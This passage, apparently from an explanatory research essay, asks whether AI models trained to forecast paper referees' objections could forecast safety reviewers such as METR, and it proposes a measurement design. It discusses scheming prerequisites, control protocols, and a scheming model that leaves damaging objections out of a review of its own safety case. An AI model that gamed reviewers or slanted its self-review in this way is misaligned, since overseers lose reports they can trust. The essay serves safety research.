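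General ability mattered surprisingly little there too. PaperScorer's 3-billion-parameter version did about as well as the larger ones, and Konan and colleagues found that starting from a newer Qwen model hardly changed accuracy. All these models may have learned the same shallow cues from fine-tuning, or decisions may be so noisy that understanding the paper better barely improves predictions. Either way, PaperScorer's success is weak evidence of skill that could transfer.

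Models may also reason about graders only in certain settings. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that thinks explicitly about graders on programming tasks resembling its training, but in ordinary chat falls back on simpler habits of pleasing the user. A risk report is a long prose document with no unit tests or final score, so a model that reasons about graders whenever it writes code might never do so while drafting a safety argument.

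Research on related skills has had mixed results. In 2025 Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam used reinforcement learning to train small language models on theory-of-mind puzzles, which ask what a character in a story believes. The models improved on puzzles like the ones they had practised but not on puzzles of a different design, and with longer training they increasingly exploited statistical patterns in the practice sets. But when Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and colleagues trained a model to forecast events in the news, its confidence also became better calibrated on unrelated benchmarks. Calibration is useful for any forecast, but a model can be well calibrated without knowing what METR will object to.

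The two sides mostly describe different systems. The disappointing results come from fairly small models trained on a narrow task, and the encouraging ones from large general models without such training. It is therefore reasonable to expect little carry-over from a specialist like PaperScorer and rather more from a general model that is good at both. The general models matter more for safety because they are the ones companies use to write code, run experiments and draft reports.

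### Useful research before dangerous scheming?

In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave three prerequisites for scheming. The model must have situational awareness, which includes understanding that it is an AI in training and how the training works. It must care about what happens beyond the "episode", the stretch of activity that training directly rewards. And it must aim for reward because it expects this to give it or other AI systems more power later.

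Of these prerequisites, skill at forecasting safety reviewers could be part of situational awareness, because a model that knows how people will evaluate it understands more of its situation. The skill could also make the power-seeking strategy more attractive by improving its odds of success. But it doesn't give a model long-term goals. Experienced scientists routinely predict referees' objections without plotting against them, and a model could do so for the same ordinary reasons.

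Researchers disagree about how much useful work AI could do before scheming became a serious danger. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argue that developers should plan for models that can speed up research a great deal but still can't get past well-designed safeguards. If developers build the safeguards as if the model were scheming, they argue, they can use its work without settling whether it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more pessimistic. They argue that an AI able to solve the hard problems of alignment would have to be too capable for anyone to safely trust it with them.

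Much of this disagreement depends on whether the useful and the dangerous abilities develop together. A research assistant needs to find flaws and know the norms of its field, but it has less need to know what a particular reviewer tends to overlook. If these abilities can be separated, developers could benefit from the first two while the third stayed weak.

Work on referees provides some evidence that forecasting and flaw-finding are separable skills. In Teo and colleagues' comparison, AgentReview matched the referees' emphasis closely but missed nearly all the planted contradictions. But the strongest general models often do fairly well at both skills without specific training for either, which fits the pessimists' view a little better. Neither finding comes close to settling the dispute about far more capable systems.

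Forecasting an objection also falls far short of defeating a reviewer. METR can ask for more evidence, run its own tests and compare a company's claims with what happens after release. Shlegeris and Greenblatt's plan can work even if models are capable of scheming, as long as they can't succeed at it. Strong forecasting skill wouldn't refute that plan, but it would be a good reason not to rely on safeguards that work only while the model can't guess what reviewers care about.

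Honest authors can use the same skill to improve their evidence. If someone at Anthropic had asked a good forecaster about the draft survey, the company might have surveyed more people, worded the questions neutrally and offered an answer such as "<1% chance", all of which METR later recommended. These changes would have made the survey more informative, whatever it showed about the risk. Weakening a claim that goes beyond the evidence is an equally legitimate response to a forecast.

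Safety reviewers could also use a model's list of likely objections as a first draft. This would leave them more time for questions that require private evidence, and the list might remind them of a problem they had missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A weakness of this arrangement is that Claude was reviewing an argument about the safety of Claude models. A scheming model would have a reason to leave out the most damaging objection, and even an honest one might share blind spots with the models under assessment. Such a review can add objections to a human reviewer's list, but nobody should be reassured about a point because the model didn't object to it.

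### A test with papers and published safety reviews

Researchers could measure transfer by giving the same models both kinds of forecast to make.

1. Collect recent conference papers with their reviews, and risk reports with their published safety reviews. All the reviews must be newer than the models' training data, and each must go with the version of the document that the reviewer read.
2. Give each model the document and ask for the ten objections the reviewer is most likely to raise.
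3. Have people who don't know where each forecast came from decide which of the reviewer's actual objections it matched.
4. Score three kinds of control in the same way: a generic list, forecasts for a different reviewer, and the models' general ability.

The generic list contains the ten most common objections from earlier reviews of the same kind, and whoever compiles it doesn't see the new document. Suppose that a set of safety reviews contains 40 objections, of which the list matches 16 (40%) and the model 18 (45%). Suppose also that on conference papers the list matches 25% and the same model 50%. The raw figures of 50% and 45% make it look as if nearly all the skill carried over. But the list had already done most of the work on the safety reviews:

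share of the remaining objections = (model − list) / (100% − list)

This gives 25/75, or 33%, for the papers and 5/60, or 8%, for the safety reviews. On this measure, the model's advantage was about three quarters smaller for safety reviews than for papers.

Even the 8% might be luck. The model and the list could both match 12 of the 40 objections, with 6 more matched only by the model and 4 only by the list. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 4 would occur about 75% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 780 objections to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of five points, assuming the model and the list disagreed as often as in this example. That is 23 times as many as the three METR reviews contain. They would need even more because objections within one review aren't independent. ICLR could supply many times that number, but at the present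 rate safety reviewers would take many years to produce enough.

A small collection could still reveal a large effect. If the model matched 70% of the objections and the list matched 40%, a few dozen would probably be enough to show that the model was better. It would also help if more organisations published full reviews with itemised objections, as METR does.

The control with a different reviewer tests whether the model's forecasts depend on anything specific to the evaluator. The researchers would show the model METR's past reviews and ask it to forecast METR's next one, then ask for the same forecast after showing it another organisation's past reviews. They would score both forecasts against the review METR wrote. If the first matched 45% of the review and the second 44%, the model would be forecasting safety reviewers in general and using almost nothing specific to METR.

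Real pairs of reviews of the same document are rare and not fully independent. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the 2025 pilot report, but METR had a draft of that review while writing its own. The August 2026 report allows another possible comparison, since Claude and the METR reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, reviewed the same section. If the version METR received already contained Claude's review, any overlap could be due to the METR reviewers having read it. A clean comparison would require each reviewer to finish before seeing the other's work.

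General ability is the hardest thing to rule out. Suppose that researchers tested many models and found a correlation of 0.6 between their scores on papers and on safety reviews, both measured relative to the generic list. That looks like a shared forecasting skill. But suppose general ability, measured on unrelated reasoning tests, had a correlation of 0.7 with the paper scores and 0.8 with the safety scores. The correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

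(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.04 / 0.43 = 0.09

Nearly all of the apparent link would then come from some models being better at everything.

A training experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could train one copy of a model to forecast referees' objections and another to do a different task with the same papers, such as summarising them. Both copies would start with the same general ability and read the same material, so if the forecasting copy then did better at predicting safety reviewers' objections, practice with referees would be the likely cause. The researchers should also give both copies a task that involves finding flaws but not predicting a reviewer, such as spotting planted errors in risk reports. If the forecasting copy improved equally on that task, it had probably become a better critic, whereas an improvement only in forecasting would suggest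 that it had learned something about reviewers.
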